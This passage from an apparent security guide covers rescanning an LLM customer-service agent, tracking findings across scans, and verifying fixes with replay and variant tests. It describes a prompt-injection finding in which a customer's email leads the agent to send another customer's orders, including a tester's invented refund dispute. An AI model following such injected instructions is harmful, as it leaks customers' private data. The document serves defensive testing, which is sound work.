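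*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) followed a language model application through more than 20 internal releases in four weeks. The gate's first two evaluations resulted in decisions to roll back to an earlier version. Its simulated conversations exposed errors that conventional tests had missed, such as descriptions of features that did not exist. No version that passed the gate later received a rollback decision, but those decisions came from the same gate, so they would not reflect problems it couldn't detect.

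### Changes of model, prompt, tool or data

Some changes, such as edits to prompts, can reach the agent without a release. The shop can store its prompts with the code so that a manager's edit goes through the same checks as a programmer's.

Updates to the harness need live tests even when the release notes don't mention security. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found that five coding agents averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. The researchers ran 35 successive releases of one agent, Qwen Code, on the same 50 programming tasks with the same model. The share of tasks solved did not improve significantly, and later versions used nearly twice as much computation. Every decline in quality they documented had got past the project's own automated checks. The study did not measure security, but it shows that a harness update can change an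 agent's behavior in ways that ordinary software tests miss.

For a rented model, the shop should request a version that won't change, if the provider offers one, and test any replacement before switching. If the provider announces a date for withdrawing the old version, the shop has to finish testing and any repairs by then.

Tools change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the first and latest versions of a sample of MCP servers and found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, current MCP clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. The shop therefore has to check for changes itself.

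A new data source needs a live test if outsiders can write to it. If the shop starts importing help articles from a public forum, the tester should plant an attack in a forum article, because the existing tests only put attacks in emails. If the shop adds telephone numbers to the order records, it doesn't need a new attack test, but it should reconsider the severity of finding B.

### How often to run a full scan

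Microsoft and AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, both publish advice on when to rescan. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* suggests testing high-risk agents every quarter and lower-risk ones every six months, with extra scans after significant changes such as a model upgrade or a new MCP tool. (*Red teaming* means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.) Each scan should repeat the original attacks, so that the results are comparable, and add any new attacks developed since.

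AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming* recommends automated scans on every deployment and on a schedule, plus human-led exercises at intervals that match the agent's risk. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP03 Implement continuous security validation with automated remediation* advises against limiting penetration tests to annual or quarterly cycles and recommends a new test whenever somebody changes a system prompt, a tool, a permission or the way agents work together.

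Microsoft's quarterly scan is a minimum, and AWS doesn't ask for a human exercise on every deployment, so the two companies agree more than their intervals suggest. They differ mainly on which changes call for an extra scan. Microsoft mentions system prompts as a source of new vulnerabilities, but its two examples of a significant change are larger events. A team could follow its advice and still deploy a riskier prompt the day after a quarterly scan, then not test it for three months. If harmful changes happen at random times, a quarterly scan finds them after about 45 days on average, and a half-yearly scan after about 90.

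Neither page gives data to support its recommended timing, and both companies sell the scanning services they recommend. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) also ties testing to change, proposing that a fixed set of tests be rerun whenever the model, the prompts or the document collection changes substantially. The European standard ETSI EN 304 223 calls for organisations to reassess security after major updates, according to *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions. Neither the proposal nor the requirement measures how quickly scan results go out of date.

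### How quickly MCP registry records change

The most direct measurements come from the public MCP registry, where developers list servers for agents to use. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) compared 120 copies of the registry saved over 89 days, covering 19,099 servers. Each record includes a description of at most 100 characters and details such as the version. Within 30 days, 11.9% of records had changed in some way, but only 3.3% of descriptions had.

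A simple calculation from the daily rate gives a much higher figure. On a typical day 1.465% of records changed. If each server had that chance of changing every day, the share that had changed after 30 days would be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰ = 35.8%,

which is three times the measured figure. The calculation fails because the same servers keep changing. Imagine a registry of 100 servers in which one changes every day and the other 99 never do. The daily rate is 1%, and compounding it predicts that 26 servers will have changed after 30 days, when only one has. The real registry was similar, if less extreme. Among servers with enough observations, the most active 5% produced 61% of the changes, and three quarters never changed at all.

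Rechecking only the servers that have changed most would save money, but it can miss most of the servers that change later. When Bharti ranked servers by their past description changes, the top 5% included only about 20% of the previously seen servers whose descriptions later changed.

Past changes helped predict new ones. A server whose description changed in the first half of the study had a 13.8% chance of another change in the second half, compared with 2.8% for the rest. But only 613 of 12,193 servers changed their descriptions in the first 44 days. A list of 5% of the servers holds 609, so it included nearly all of those 613. Most later changes came from servers that hadn't changed before. The ranking also couldn't include servers that joined afterwards. When those are counted, the list caught only about 10% of the servers whose descriptions changed.

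### Rechecking when a hash changes

Bharti's remedy relies on a *hash*, a short string computed from a text that almost certainly changes if the text does. The scanner stores the hash of each description with its verdict, recomputes it whenever it fetches the registry, and runs a recheck if the hash is different. In the last 30 days of the study, this would have led to about 39 rechecks a day. A periodic sweep of the whole registry covers new servers and anything else these comparisons missed. For 19,000 servers, a weekly sweep requires about 2,700 checks a day and a monthly one about 630.

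An expiry date alone isn't enough to catch outdated verdicts. Of the 18,543 current verdicts from Bharti's own scanner, 747 applied to descriptions that the registry no longer published, and only 13 of those had passed their expiry dates. In about half of the 747 cases, the description was already out of date at the time of the scan, because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. A team should therefore check both how long ago it last scanned and whether it scanned the current version.

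Hashes can also raise false alarms. An early comparison flagged 34 extra verdicts because one program removed surrounding spaces before hashing and another did not.

The study is a preprint by a single author who runs a commercial MCP scanner. The scanner's verdicts are not public, so nobody else can check those counts. The registry data are public, but with the servers' names hidden. The preprint's second version corrected five claims in the first, including its figure of about 20 daily rechecks.

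Its most important limit is that Bharti observed registry text, not what the tools did. The registry does not store the tool descriptions that a server sends to an agent, so the shop can do better by hashing the descriptions it receives directly from the courier's server. The hash should include the server's address, because Kraishan found that 370 of 8,900 servers with more than one published version had moved to a different host while keeping the same name. Many of these moves are probably routine, but the owner should know about them.

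None of these hashes covers behaviour, which can change even when a server's version number doesn't. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the responses of 59 tools on 16 real MCP servers and repeated the same requests eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses although the servers' recorded versions stayed the same. Three of the seven reported weather, so their responses were expected to change. Another three gave different error messages after a reinstallation, apparently because the installer had fetched a newer version of a library that wasn't pinned to a specific version. The researchers didn't identify any of the changes as an attack, and 16 servers are too few to estimate how often such changes happen in general.

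The shop could copy the method by looking up a test parcel with the courier's tool every day and comparing the answer with a stored one. This can miss changes too. Chen and colleagues secretly replaced an agent's tools with altered versions, and wrong values reached the agent in 15 of 16 tasks. When the tools' responses were checked first, wrong values still reached the agent in nine tasks, partly because the test requests never triggered the altered behaviour of two tools. The benchmark marked every task as a success with or without this check, so the shop couldn't rely on complaints about failed tasks to reveal a bad tool. A server that copied data to an attacker, as postmark-mcp did, could also return the expected answers. The shop's best protection against that is to send the courier nothing except a parcel number.

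### A scan budget for the shop

The shop's costs depend mainly on how often each event occurs and how much staff time it takes. Suppose programmers propose ten changes and the shop releases one new version each week. The live test set contains 300 attempts: 100 with the email from finding B and ten with each of twenty other attacks. At 73 seconds each, the attempts would take about six hours one after another, or 37 minutes split across ten copies of the agent. Assume each attempt costs $0.05 in model fees and staff time costs $60 an hour.

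One live test then costs $15 in fees. Reviewing the results takes half an hour after a release or a new data source, and two hours after a change of model, because any of the agent's behaviour may have changed. After a change to the courier's tool, someone also spends 15 minutes reading the tool's new description.

The full scan includes a day of staff time and an outside test. AWS's automated penetration testing is a reasonable guide to the price of the outside test. It costs $50 per task-hour, and AWS (2026) announced in August that customers can cap a test at, for example, 20 task-hours, which would limit the charge to about $1,000. The service tests web applications, so it would suit the shop only if its customers could also reach the agent through a web page.

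| Trigger | Times a year | Delay | Cost each time | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed change | 520 | 2 minutes | $0.02 | $10 |
| Daily checks | 365 | None | $0.02 | $7 |
| Release | 52 | About 1 hour | $45 | $2,340 |
| New model version | 4 | Under 3 hours, with the old model still in use | $135 | $540 |
| Change to the courier's tool | 3 | Up to a day to notice, then under 1½ hours without the tool | $60 | $180 |
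| New data source | 6 | About 1 hour | $45 | $270 |
| Full scan | 4 | None, as the agent stays in use | $1,495 | $5,980 |

The total is about $9,300 a year, excluding repairs. Full scans account for almost two thirds of it. Running one with every release would cost nearly $78,000, so a shop this size would need to use the cheaper automated tests to follow AWS's advice to scan on every deployment. Moving to Microsoft's half-yearly interval would save about $3,000, but this agent belongs in the high-risk group because it reads strangers' emails and can look up any customer's orders.

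A team that released a new version every working day, 250 times a year, would pay $11,250 a year for release tests, two thirds of it for staff time. It could reduce the staff cost by having software compare each result with the previous one and send a person only the differences.

The AWS service runs several tasks at once and adds their times together, so a test can use up 20 task-hours in much less than 20 hours. The test stops when it reaches the cap, even if it hasn't tried everything, and the shop should note in the scan report when this happens.

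## Tracking each finding from one scan to the next

The shop's rescanning plan produces about 950 sets of results a year. Most will list weaknesses the shop already knows about, so someone has to work out which findings are new and decide what to do when a known finding is missing from the latest report. Software can do most of this work, but it commonly marks a missing finding as fixed when it may not be.

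### Deciding whether two reports describe the same finding

Suppose a static scanner reports finding A at line 41 of `tools/help_articles.py`. A programmer adds twelve lines at the top of the file, and the next scan reports the same flaw at line 53. In version 2.1.0 of the SARIF standard, OASIS calls these two results *logically identical*, because they describe the same condition in the code even though their details differ.

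Software usually starts matching findings between scans by comparing the rule that produced each one and the file it points to. These aren't enough when a file breaks the same rule in several places, and line numbers change too easily to tell those places apart. Many programs therefore add a *fingerprint*, a short string computed from features of the finding that should stay the same when unrelated code changes.

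GitHub matches findings between scans using the rule, the file path and a single fingerprint called `primaryLocationLineHash`. The vulnerable code moved from line 41 to line 53 without changing, so the fingerprint should match and finding A should keep its history. If the scanner doesn't supply a fingerprint, GitHub's standard upload tool tries to compute one from the source file. A team that writes its own upload program has to compute missing fingerprints itself, or it may see the same finding twice.

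A *vulnerability tracker* is a program that collects findings from many scanners and records what happens to each. The open-source tracker DefectDojo has four methods for matching findings, according to its documentation (*About Deduplication*). One uses the scanner's own identifier for each finding, and another uses a hash computed from chosen fields.

If a finding's identity includes a field that changes between scans, one finding gets recorded as several. DefectDojo had this problem with Xeol, a scanner that reports software nearing or past the end of its support. A Xeol finding's severity depends on the current date, and under the old hash the finding's identity could change over time. DefectDojo now identifies these findings by title, component name and component version.

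Matching findings on too few fields merges separate flaws, which can be worse. If the shop matched only by rule and file, two unsafe file operations in one file would become one finding. If the owner had accepted the risk of the first because it could open only harmless files, the second would be accepted too, without anyone having looked at it.

The SARIF standard requires separate results for problems that a programmer can correct independently. If the email-template loader has the same flaw as the file tool, the loader's flaw should therefore have its own entry. The shop can link that entry to finding A, whose closing condition covers both routes.

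### Matching the results of live tests

A live attack gives the software no line of code to compare, so the shop can match on the attack's *goal* and *route* instead. The goal is the security rule the attacker wants to break, and the route runs from the material the attacker controls to the harmful action. In finding B, the goal is to get another customer's orders to someone who has no right to see them, and the route runs from a customer's email through the order tool to the email tool.

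A second email with different wording but the same goal and route belongs to finding B. A hostile help article that causes the same disclosure takes a different route, and the shop should track it separately because a filter on incoming mail wouldn't stop it.

The attack's wording, its success rate and the model version belong in the record of each test, not in the finding's identity. If the identity included the model version, replacing the model would close finding B and open a new finding with no history, just when the shop needed to compare the attack's success rates on the old and new models.

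SARIF can hold this information because it allows rule names with several parts, such as `order-disclosure/customer-email`, and lets the tool that produces the results define its own fingerprints. But GitHub uses only its own fingerprints, so the shop would need another program to match findings from its live tests between scans.

### How software closes findings

SARIF has an optional field that labels each result "new", "unchanged", "updated" or "absent" relative to an earlier scan. An "absent" result was detected in the earlier scan but not in the current one. OASIS notes that a tracker might respond to an "absent" result by resolving the issue. A "pass" is better evidence of a fix than an absence, because it means the scanner evaluated the rule and found no problem.

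When a programmer proposes a repair on GitHub, the scanner checks the changed code. If the repair fixes the problem, GitHub closes the *alert*, its name for a displayed finding. The repair may exist in only one *branch*, a separate line of development of the same code. GitHub's *Resolving code scanning alerts* explains that an alert's page shows its status on the default branch, even when the status on another branch is different. The shop should therefore check the branch it releases the agent from.

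A person can also dismiss an alert without changing the code. This closes the alert on every branch, and later scans won't raise one for the same code.

DefectDojo's *Reimport* describes how the tracker compares a new report with the findings it already holds for that test. The tracker adds new findings, leaves matching ones alone, closes those missing from the new report and reopens closed ones that return. Closing and reopening are on by default, but a team can turn them off. If reopening is off, a closed finding that returns stays closed and only receives a note, so a failed repair could easily go unnoticed.

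The security company Aikido follows a similar rule. According to *Why Was an Issue Marked as Solved*, Aikido's software marks an issue "Solved" when the latest scan no longer detects it. This can happen simply because somebody switched the scan to a different branch.

### How an unrepaired finding disappears

Moving code often makes an old finding look new. If a programmer renames `help_articles.py`, GitHub closes the old alert and opens another for the same flaw. The shop then appears to have fixed one flaw and introduced another that day. DefectDojo can make the same mistake if it matches a scanner's findings by line number or file path, though its paid version can follow a finding that has moved.

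A scanner update that renames a rule has the same effect, because GitHub needs the rule's identifier to stay the same between scans. If the update narrows the rule instead, the finding may disappear without a replacement.

Updating the tracker can close findings even when neither the agent nor the scanner has changed. Version 3.3 of DefectDojo changed how it computes hashes for three kinds of scan. Unless the team recomputes the stored hashes, importing an unchanged report closes every affected finding and creates it again. The new copies aren't linked to earlier decisions, such as an owner's acceptance of a risk.

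A tracker can also mark findings as fixed when a failed scan produces an empty report. DefectDojo displays the warning "Closed All Open Findings" when an import closes findings and matches none of the existing ones. However, the warning appears after the findings have closed, and a scan that crashed halfway might match a few findings and not trigger it. The shop therefore has to check for failed scans before the import. That check should also look for serious errors that the scanner reported in its own operation, which OASIS advises tools to treat as a failure of the whole run.

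A successful scan can cause a similar problem if it covers only part of the agent. If the shop scans just the email tool and imports the result over a full scan, DefectDojo closes the findings in every other tool, then reopens them after the next full scan. DefectDojo recommends keeping results for each scope in a separate test, or turning off automatic closure for the partial scan.

In a live test, an attack may fail by chance, or the attacker's email may never reach the agent because the test mailbox is offline. A positive control, such as an ordinary question the agent must answer, would reveal the mailbox problem.

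### Servers that vanished within three days

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) measured how often MCP servers on the public internet disappeared between scans. He searched eleven sources, including package registries and internet-scanning services, in four runs during July 2026. His software confirmed 640 different servers and tested 414 of them for vulnerabilities. He reported 68 vulnerabilities to the servers' maintainers.

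The third run, on 21 July, confirmed 464 servers. Three days later, 193 of them (41.6%) no longer responded as valid MCP servers. A tracker that closes any finding missing from the latest scan would have marked every weakness on those servers as fixed. Padilla attributes the turnover to temporary deployments, such as test versions and servers running on developers' laptops. He warns that a vulnerable server may return at a different address, and concludes that its disappearance does not prove that it was fixed.

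The 41.6% probably includes some servers that were still running. Padilla's software counted a server only if it answered an opening request correctly. A server could therefore drop out because it responded slowly, which might mean nothing, or because it had started to require a password, which would improve security. The number of confirmed servers had also risen from 140 to 464 between the second and third runs, although the list of candidate addresses grew by only 13%, so the software's ability to confirm servers may have varied between runs.

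Of the 41 servers rated critical in the third run, nine were missing from the fourth. In his introduction, Padilla describes these nine as "remediated or decommissioned", but the scan results don't show which of these happened to each server, and a temporary fault is also possible. He tracked repairs separately, through maintainers' responses.

The study's only author used his own tools, and the turnover figure comes from one pair of runs. A courier company's server is probably more stable than a developer's experiment, so the shop shouldn't expect a 40% chance of losing it. The shop should still record a failed connection as a test that didn't happen.

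A finding can also disappear between scans while the server stays online. Padilla's tester gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100 and omits those below 40 from its SARIF report. Some scores depend on how long the server takes to reply, so a change in network speed could remove a finding from the report.

### States a finding can be in

AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP01 Integrate AI-powered vulnerability scanning across the development lifecycle* advises teams to track findings "through to resolution", but gives no test for deciding that a finding is resolved. The shop could use six states:

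| State | What permits the move into it | Who may approve the move |
|---|---|---|
| Open | A scanner or tester reports a suspected vulnerability | Nobody needs to |
| Fix awaiting verification | A named version contains the mitigation, and the team has written a closing condition | The person who made the change |
| Verified | A complete test of that version meets the closing condition, and the positive control succeeds | Someone who didn't make the change |
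| Risk accepted | There is a written reason for leaving the weakness, a description of the possible harm and an expiry date | The agent's owner |
| Inconclusive | A test failed, a known finding disappeared without explanation, or a change made earlier evidence out of date | Nobody needs to, so software can do it |
| Reopened | New evidence shows that a finding marked verified no longer meets its closing condition | Anyone who supplies the evidence |

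An inconclusive finding still counts as unresolved. It returns to open if somebody reproduces the problem, and becomes verified only if a test meets the closing condition. If a risk acceptance expires and the owner doesn't renew it, the finding returns to open. False reports leave the list after a second person checks the reason, and duplicates stay linked to the original.

Finding B needs extra care because its closing condition allows some successful attacks. Setting that limit means accepting the remaining risk, so the owner should approve it before the test. One success in a later test may fall within the limit, but if a real attacker obtains a customer's orders, the shop should reopen the finding even if the test results stay within the limit. If the shop changes its model, finding B should move from verified to inconclusive until someone repeats the test.

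Existing tools don't enforce these rules by themselves. On GitHub, anyone with permission to change the code can dismiss an alert. GitHub records the reason, but the comment is optional, so a programmer could dismiss an alert about their own code with little explanation. GitHub can also link an alert to an *issue*, a record of work to be done, where the shop could keep the finding's state and approvals.

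In DefectDojo, a finding that someone closes by hand will reopen if the scanner still reports it. The documentation suggests marking the finding as a false positive, out of scope or risk accepted to keep it closed. Someone might pick a label just to silence the finding, so the team should require a reason that fits the label. The team should also turn off automatic closure and have its own software mark findings missing from a later scan as inconclusive.

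### What VEX status terms mean

A supplier may know that its product contains a flawed package but that nobody can exploit the flaw there. It can tell customers this in a *VEX* (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) statement, which names a product, a vulnerability and one of four statuses. "Not affected" means the customer doesn't need to act, and "affected" means the supplier recommends some action. "Fixed" means the named version contains a fix, and "under investigation" means the supplier doesn't yet know whether the product is affected.

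These terms suit finding A fairly well. If the shop sold its agent to other companies, it would list the current version as affected and the repaired one as fixed. VEX doesn't require proof that a fix works, so when the shop receives a VEX statement about somebody else's package, it should treat "fixed" as awaiting verification.

A supplier that chooses "not affected" has to give a reason, and one standard reason is that an attacker cannot control the vulnerable code. This may be true of an ordinary program that always passes a fixed file name to a package. But if the shop's agent lets the model choose the file name, an attacker may be able to influence that choice through an email, so the shop would have to check whether the supplier's reason still held.

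Finding B doesn't fit the four terms well. If a mail filter reduced successful attacks from 12 in 100 to 2 in 100, "fixed" would wrongly suggest that the weakness was gone. "Affected" would be more accurate, with a note giving the measured rate, the test conditions and the remaining restrictions. An accepted risk is also "affected", because accepting a weakness doesn't remove it.

Another permitted reason for "not affected" is that existing protections prevent exploitation. That reason wouldn't cover the whole weakness in finding B, because the rule about the email tool's recipients prevents only one of its consequences. A statement about finding B would also need to identify the model and prompts, as well as the agent's version number.

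### What to store with each result

When an incoming result matches an existing finding, DefectDojo discards the new copy. It updates two fields about available fixes and otherwise leaves the finding alone. If finding B's success rate rose from 12% to 31%, the tracker might therefore keep only the old number. The shop should save every original report, along with a record like this:

| Item | Example for finding B |
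|---|---|
| Agent | The release number and the exact version of the code |
| Model | The provider's full version name and the settings used |
| Prompts | The version of the system prompt and of each tool description |
| Tools | The version of each tool, with a hash of the courier's tool descriptions |
| Scanner and test | The versions of the scanner, the attack email and the program that checks for success |
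| Settings | 100 attempts, a new conversation each time and the permissions in force |
| Outcome | 12 successes, 88 failures, no errors, and a correct answer to an ordinary question |
| Raw output | Every message and tool call, stored with restricted access |
| Closing condition | The exact wording, the date and the name of whoever approved it |

The outcome should list errors separately from failed attacks. If 28 of the 100 attempts had timed out, only 72 attacks would have been completed, and 12 successes would be a rate of about 17%.

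If the closing condition changes, the shop should keep the old wording and record the reason for the change. Otherwise someone could relax the limit after seeing a disappointing result, and a later reader wouldn't know.

For each import, DefectDojo can store a version, a branch or tag, a build identifier and an identifier for the exact state of the code. None of these fields is specifically for the model or prompt. The shop could number each full record and put that number in the build field, so that anyone reading the tracker could look up the record.

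### Findings A and B through four scans

With these rules, the shop's records might develop as follows. The numbers for finding B refer to the tester's original email.

| Scan | Evidence on finding A | State of A | Evidence on finding B | State of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The static scanner reports line 41, and a direct call to the tool returns the customer list | Open | 12 of 100 attacks succeed | Open |
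| 2 | The static scanner no longer reports the flaw, but the direct call still returns the list | Inconclusive, then open | 11 of 100 attacks succeed, and a tester reports a second email with the same goal and route | Open, with the second report linked as a duplicate |
| 3 | The tool now checks the full path and refuses the direct call, but nobody has tested the template loader | Fix awaiting verification | With a new mail filter, 2 of 100 attacks succeed | Fix awaiting verification |
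| 4 | Every known route refuses files outside the folder, and the article on returns still opens | Verified | 3 of 100 attacks succeed, but the shop hasn't run the larger test in the closing condition | Fix awaiting verification |

Finding A disappeared in the second scan because a programmer had added a type check, which the scanner mistook for a protection. With automatic closure, the tracker would have marked the flaw as fixed. The type check would have stayed in the code, so later scans would probably have missed the flaw too and left the finding closed.

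The duplicate came from a tester who had invented a refund dispute to make the agent forward the orders. If the shop had not matched findings by goal and route, it would have listed three findings and might have asked two people to work on the same weakness. The shop keeps the new email as another attack for testing finding B.

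## Verifying a fix in the agent's code

After the third scan, finding A was awaiting verification. The file tool refused `../orders/all-customers.csv`, but nobody had tested the email-template loader. Verifying the repair takes five steps:

1. State the security rule that the flaw broke.
2. Reproduce the flaw on the old version.
3. Replay the same attack on the new version.
4. Test other routes to the same operation.
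5. Confirm that permitted use still works.

These steps suit finding A because it behaves the same way each time. A weakness that appears on only some attempts, such as finding B or a code flaw that depends on timing, also needs repeated trials.

### The five steps applied to finding A

The shop's closing condition requires the harness to refuse every file outside `help-articles`. A test that applied this condition to the template loader would fail even when the loader worked correctly, because the loader has to read from `email-templates`. The shop therefore changes the rule to "each loader may open only files inside its own folder" and keeps the old wording on record. The new rule doesn't mention the two dots because they are only one way to break it.

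Next, the tester installs the old version in a separate environment and creates an `orders` folder beside it, with an invented customer file containing a random phrase. If a direct call to the file tool returns the phrase, the test can detect the flaw. If it doesn't, perhaps because the test account can't read the folder, then a refusal by the new version wouldn't show that the flaw is fixed. The test should also print the version it loaded, because a computer with several copies of a package can easily run the wrong one.

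The tester then makes the same call to the new version. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) adds a run in which the tester removes the patch and checks that the attack works again. This makes it unlikely that the new version refused the call because of some other difference, such as a moved folder. The paper's automated system wrote patches for 23 findings, and all 23 passed this test. But the results come from the system's own transcript, and the researchers did not rerun the tests to confirm them. A patch that blocked only the reported attack would also have passed.

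To test other routes, the tester first gives the file tool different inputs. The dots can go in the middle of the name, the name can be a full path from the top of the disk, or a link inside `help-articles` can point to another folder. A small change in input can get past a fix. In one case from *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026), a study of vulnerabilities that took several patches to fix, the first patch checked a count, but a negative value could pass the check. The complete fix came 18 days later.

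For finding A, a repair that compares paths as plain text has a similar gap. The path of a folder named `help-articles-old` begins with the same characters as that of `help-articles`, so a check on the opening characters would let its files through. The shop's repair avoids this:

```python
folder = Path("help-articles").resolve()
target = (folder / name).resolve()
if not target.is_relative_to(folder):
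    raise PermissionError("File is outside help-articles")
```

Here `resolve()` works out the dots and follows any links, and `is_relative_to()` compares whole folder names.

The tester also has to look for different code that does the same thing, by searching the harness for every place that opens a file and checking whether the model or an email can influence the file name. If a programmer has added the same check in two places, the tester should look for others that need it. Some incomplete fixes in the Linux kernel changed several similar components and missed others, according to *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025). Its researchers extracted patterns of edits from 1,615 vulnerability fixes, looked for similar components that lacked the same edit, and found two new problem cases.

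Finally, the tester opens the article on returns and loads an ordinary template. Each route needs its own positive control, because a working file tool doesn't show that the template loader was running.

The results for three successive repairs might look like this:

| Test | Original code | Rejects names that begin with two dots | Checks the full path in the file tool | Checks the full path in both loaders |
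|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack through the file tool | File returned | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Dots in the middle of the name | File returned | File returned | Refused | Refused |
| Full path from the top of the disk | File returned | File returned | Refused | Refused |
| Original attack through the template loader | File returned | File returned | File returned | Refused |
| Article on returns and an ordinary template | Both open | Both open | Both open | Both open |

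A replay test would have passed all three repairs. More automated tests help, but *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch can pass a replay, the project's own tests and a search for similar attacks and still leave the defect reachable through another path. Somebody has to read the code to know which paths exist. Repairs can also introduce new flaws, so the shop should rerun every row of the table if a programmer changes the path check again.

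### A fix that missed a second path

*Beyond the Patch*, a November 2026 study by the independent researcher Chaitanya Garware, documents a real fix that passed a replay test but failed a variant test. The fix was to PraisonAI, a framework for building agents that can load a tool from a Python file in the folder where it is running. Loading the file runs whatever code it contains. The security rule is that untrusted references to tools must not run local code unless the operator has turned that feature on.

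PraisonAI broke this rule, and CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, lists the flaw as CVE-2026-40287. The maintainers made two pieces of loading code check the operator's setting, but did not add the check to a third that did the same job, loading tools through a template feature called `tool_override`. The catalogue later listed that omission as CVE-2026-44334 and describes it as a bypass of the first patch.

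Garware placed a harmless file where the loaders would find it, turned the operator's setting off and tried both paths. He chose the second path by reading the source code, not by varying the original attack. The results for three versions were:

| PraisonAI version | Replay test, through the originally reported path | Variant test, through `tool_override` |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | Violation | Violation |
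| 4.6.31 | No violation observed | Violation |
| 4.6.32 | No violation observed | No violation observed |

A team that ran only the replay test would have declared version 4.6.31 fixed. Relying on the advisory's version number would have been worse. The records for the first vulnerability list 4.5.139 as the fixed release, but Garware inspected the published packages and found that the check first appears in 4.5.140.

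The last row of the table also does not show that PraisonAI 4.6.32 obeys the rule everywhere. Garware mentions another loading path with the same weakness, which was publicly documented and still unpatched when he wrote. Because it was unpatched, he did not build a test for it, and he writes that any examination would follow coordinated disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw to the maintainers before publishing details.

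### Three verdicts and a positive control

A test that can only pass or fail has no good way to report that the test itself broke. Garware's tests therefore return one of three verdicts:

| Permitted action (positive control) | Forbidden action | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Any result | Inconclusive |
| Succeeds | Happens | Violation |
| Succeeds | Does not happen | No violation observed |

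As a positive control, the PraisonAI tests loaded the same harmless file with the operator's setting turned on. The file ran through both paths, confirming that the test could reach the intended code. When the file then failed to run with the setting off, a missing file or a misspelled function name was unlikely to be the cause.

The file also wrote two markers, one to show it had started and another to show the forbidden action had taken effect. If the first appeared without the second, the verdict was "inconclusive", because the file might have crashed halfway through.

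"No violation observed" covers only one test, one version and one configuration. The shop needs that verdict on every route it has identified before finding A can meet its closing condition.

Strict use of the positive control means a real violation could go unnoticed, because the verdict is "inconclusive" if the forbidden action happens but the control fails for an unrelated reason. Garware accepts this risk to avoid false assurance. Someone at the shop should look at any inconclusive result the same day.

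Garware also checked the tests themselves with 14 scenarios. Two were healthy runs, one on a vulnerable version and one on a patched version, and both gave the right verdict. The other 12 each contained a deliberate fault. Ten of these faults, such as a failed control, a missing loader, an empty record or the wrong installed version, kept the test from working properly, and all ten runs gave "inconclusive".

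The remaining two faults involved a marker left behind by an earlier run, which a poorly designed test might report as a new violation. Garware's test writes a new random code into the marker each time, so it ignored the old one. When he tried a marker with a fixed name on another framework, the leftover marker produced a false violation.

The shop could run a few checks of this kind in an afternoon. It might point the test for finding A at an empty folder, or misspell the file tool's function name, and make sure the result is "inconclusive" rather than a pass.

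### Five other fixes, and a wrong version range

Garware also tested five repaired flaws in three other agent frameworks, comparing a version from before each fix with one from after it:

| Framework and component | Rule | Violation | No violation observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langroid, file tools | Read and write only inside the workspace | 0.63.0 | 0.64.0 |
| Langroid, expression evaluator | Expressions written by the model cannot reach dangerous built-in functions | 0.65.1 | 0.65.2 |
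| Langroid, tool dispatch | Only an authorised sender can trigger a tool | 0.65.2 | 0.65.3 |
| Agno, Python tools | Read only inside the base folder | 2.3.23 | 2.3.24 |
| CrewAI, file writer | Write only inside the target folder | 1.11.0 | 1.11.1 |

All five fixes held against the inputs he tried. Langroid 0.65.2 appears in both columns because it repaired the evaluator but still ran a tool for a forged sender. The evaluator result applies only when the `full_eval` setting is on, as in that vulnerability's advisory. A statement that "0.65.2 is fixed" would therefore need to name the flaw and the setting.

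A dependency check that used the version range in outside databases would have missed the CrewAI flaw in version 1.11.0. The CVE record links to the code change that repaired the flaw but names no fixed version. The databases listed versions up to 1.10.2rc1, a test release, as affected, which implied that the next stable release, 1.11.0, was safe. Garware ran 1.11.0 and found that a file name with dots in it could still cause a write outside the target folder. Version 1.11.1 blocked the write. Garware hadn't tested every release in between, so he doesn't claim that 1.11.1 was the earliest fixed version.

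He also examined an advisory for LlamaIndex, another framework, and found that the function it named was identical in the "vulnerable" and "fixed" versions. This could mean that the flaw was never fixed, or that the fix was in other code that calls the function. He couldn't tell which, so he left the case out. Comparing two versions of a file can suggest where to test, but confirming a fix still requires running the test.

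Garware chose the study's cases himself, partly because he could reproduce them offline, and nobody else has repeated the tests. He had also reported one of the Langroid flaws, which he used only to calibrate the method. He ran the tests of file boundaries only on Windows, where paths and links work differently than on other systems. The main limit is that PraisonAI is the only case in which a replay test and a variant test disagreed about the same version. In the other five, he varied the input to the same code, so the study can't show how often a fix misses a second path.

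It also doesn't show that an outsider could have attacked PraisonAI this way, because Garware put the file in place himself and called the loading functions directly. For two of the Langroid flaws, he also passed a hostile message through the framework's normal message handling and got the same verdicts. The shop could run both kinds of test for finding A. Direct calls would show whether each loader follows the rule, and a message sent through the whole harness would show whether an attacker's file name reaches the loader at all.

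### How often a passing replay misleads

Two larger studies measured how often patches that AI agents wrote for conventional software pass a replay and then fail stronger tests. Neither study covers agent frameworks, but a team whose programmers use coding agents may well receive patches like these.

*PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI agents on repairing 213 vulnerabilities in C and C++ programs. Each agent received the program, an input that made it crash and a report of the crash. The researchers had moved old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the programs and rewritten the surrounding code, so that an agent couldn't repeat a published patch from its training data.

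They then applied progressively stronger checks. They replayed the original input, then used fuzzing to find other inputs that triggered the same vulnerability and ran those too. Fuzzing produced dozens of related attacks for most vulnerabilities. They also ran harmless inputs and the project's own tests, comparing the results with those from a patch they had checked by hand. A patch counted as a solution only if it blocked all the attacks and preserved the program's normal behaviour.

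| Agent | Blocked the original attack | Blocked all related attacks | Preserved normal behaviour | Solved |
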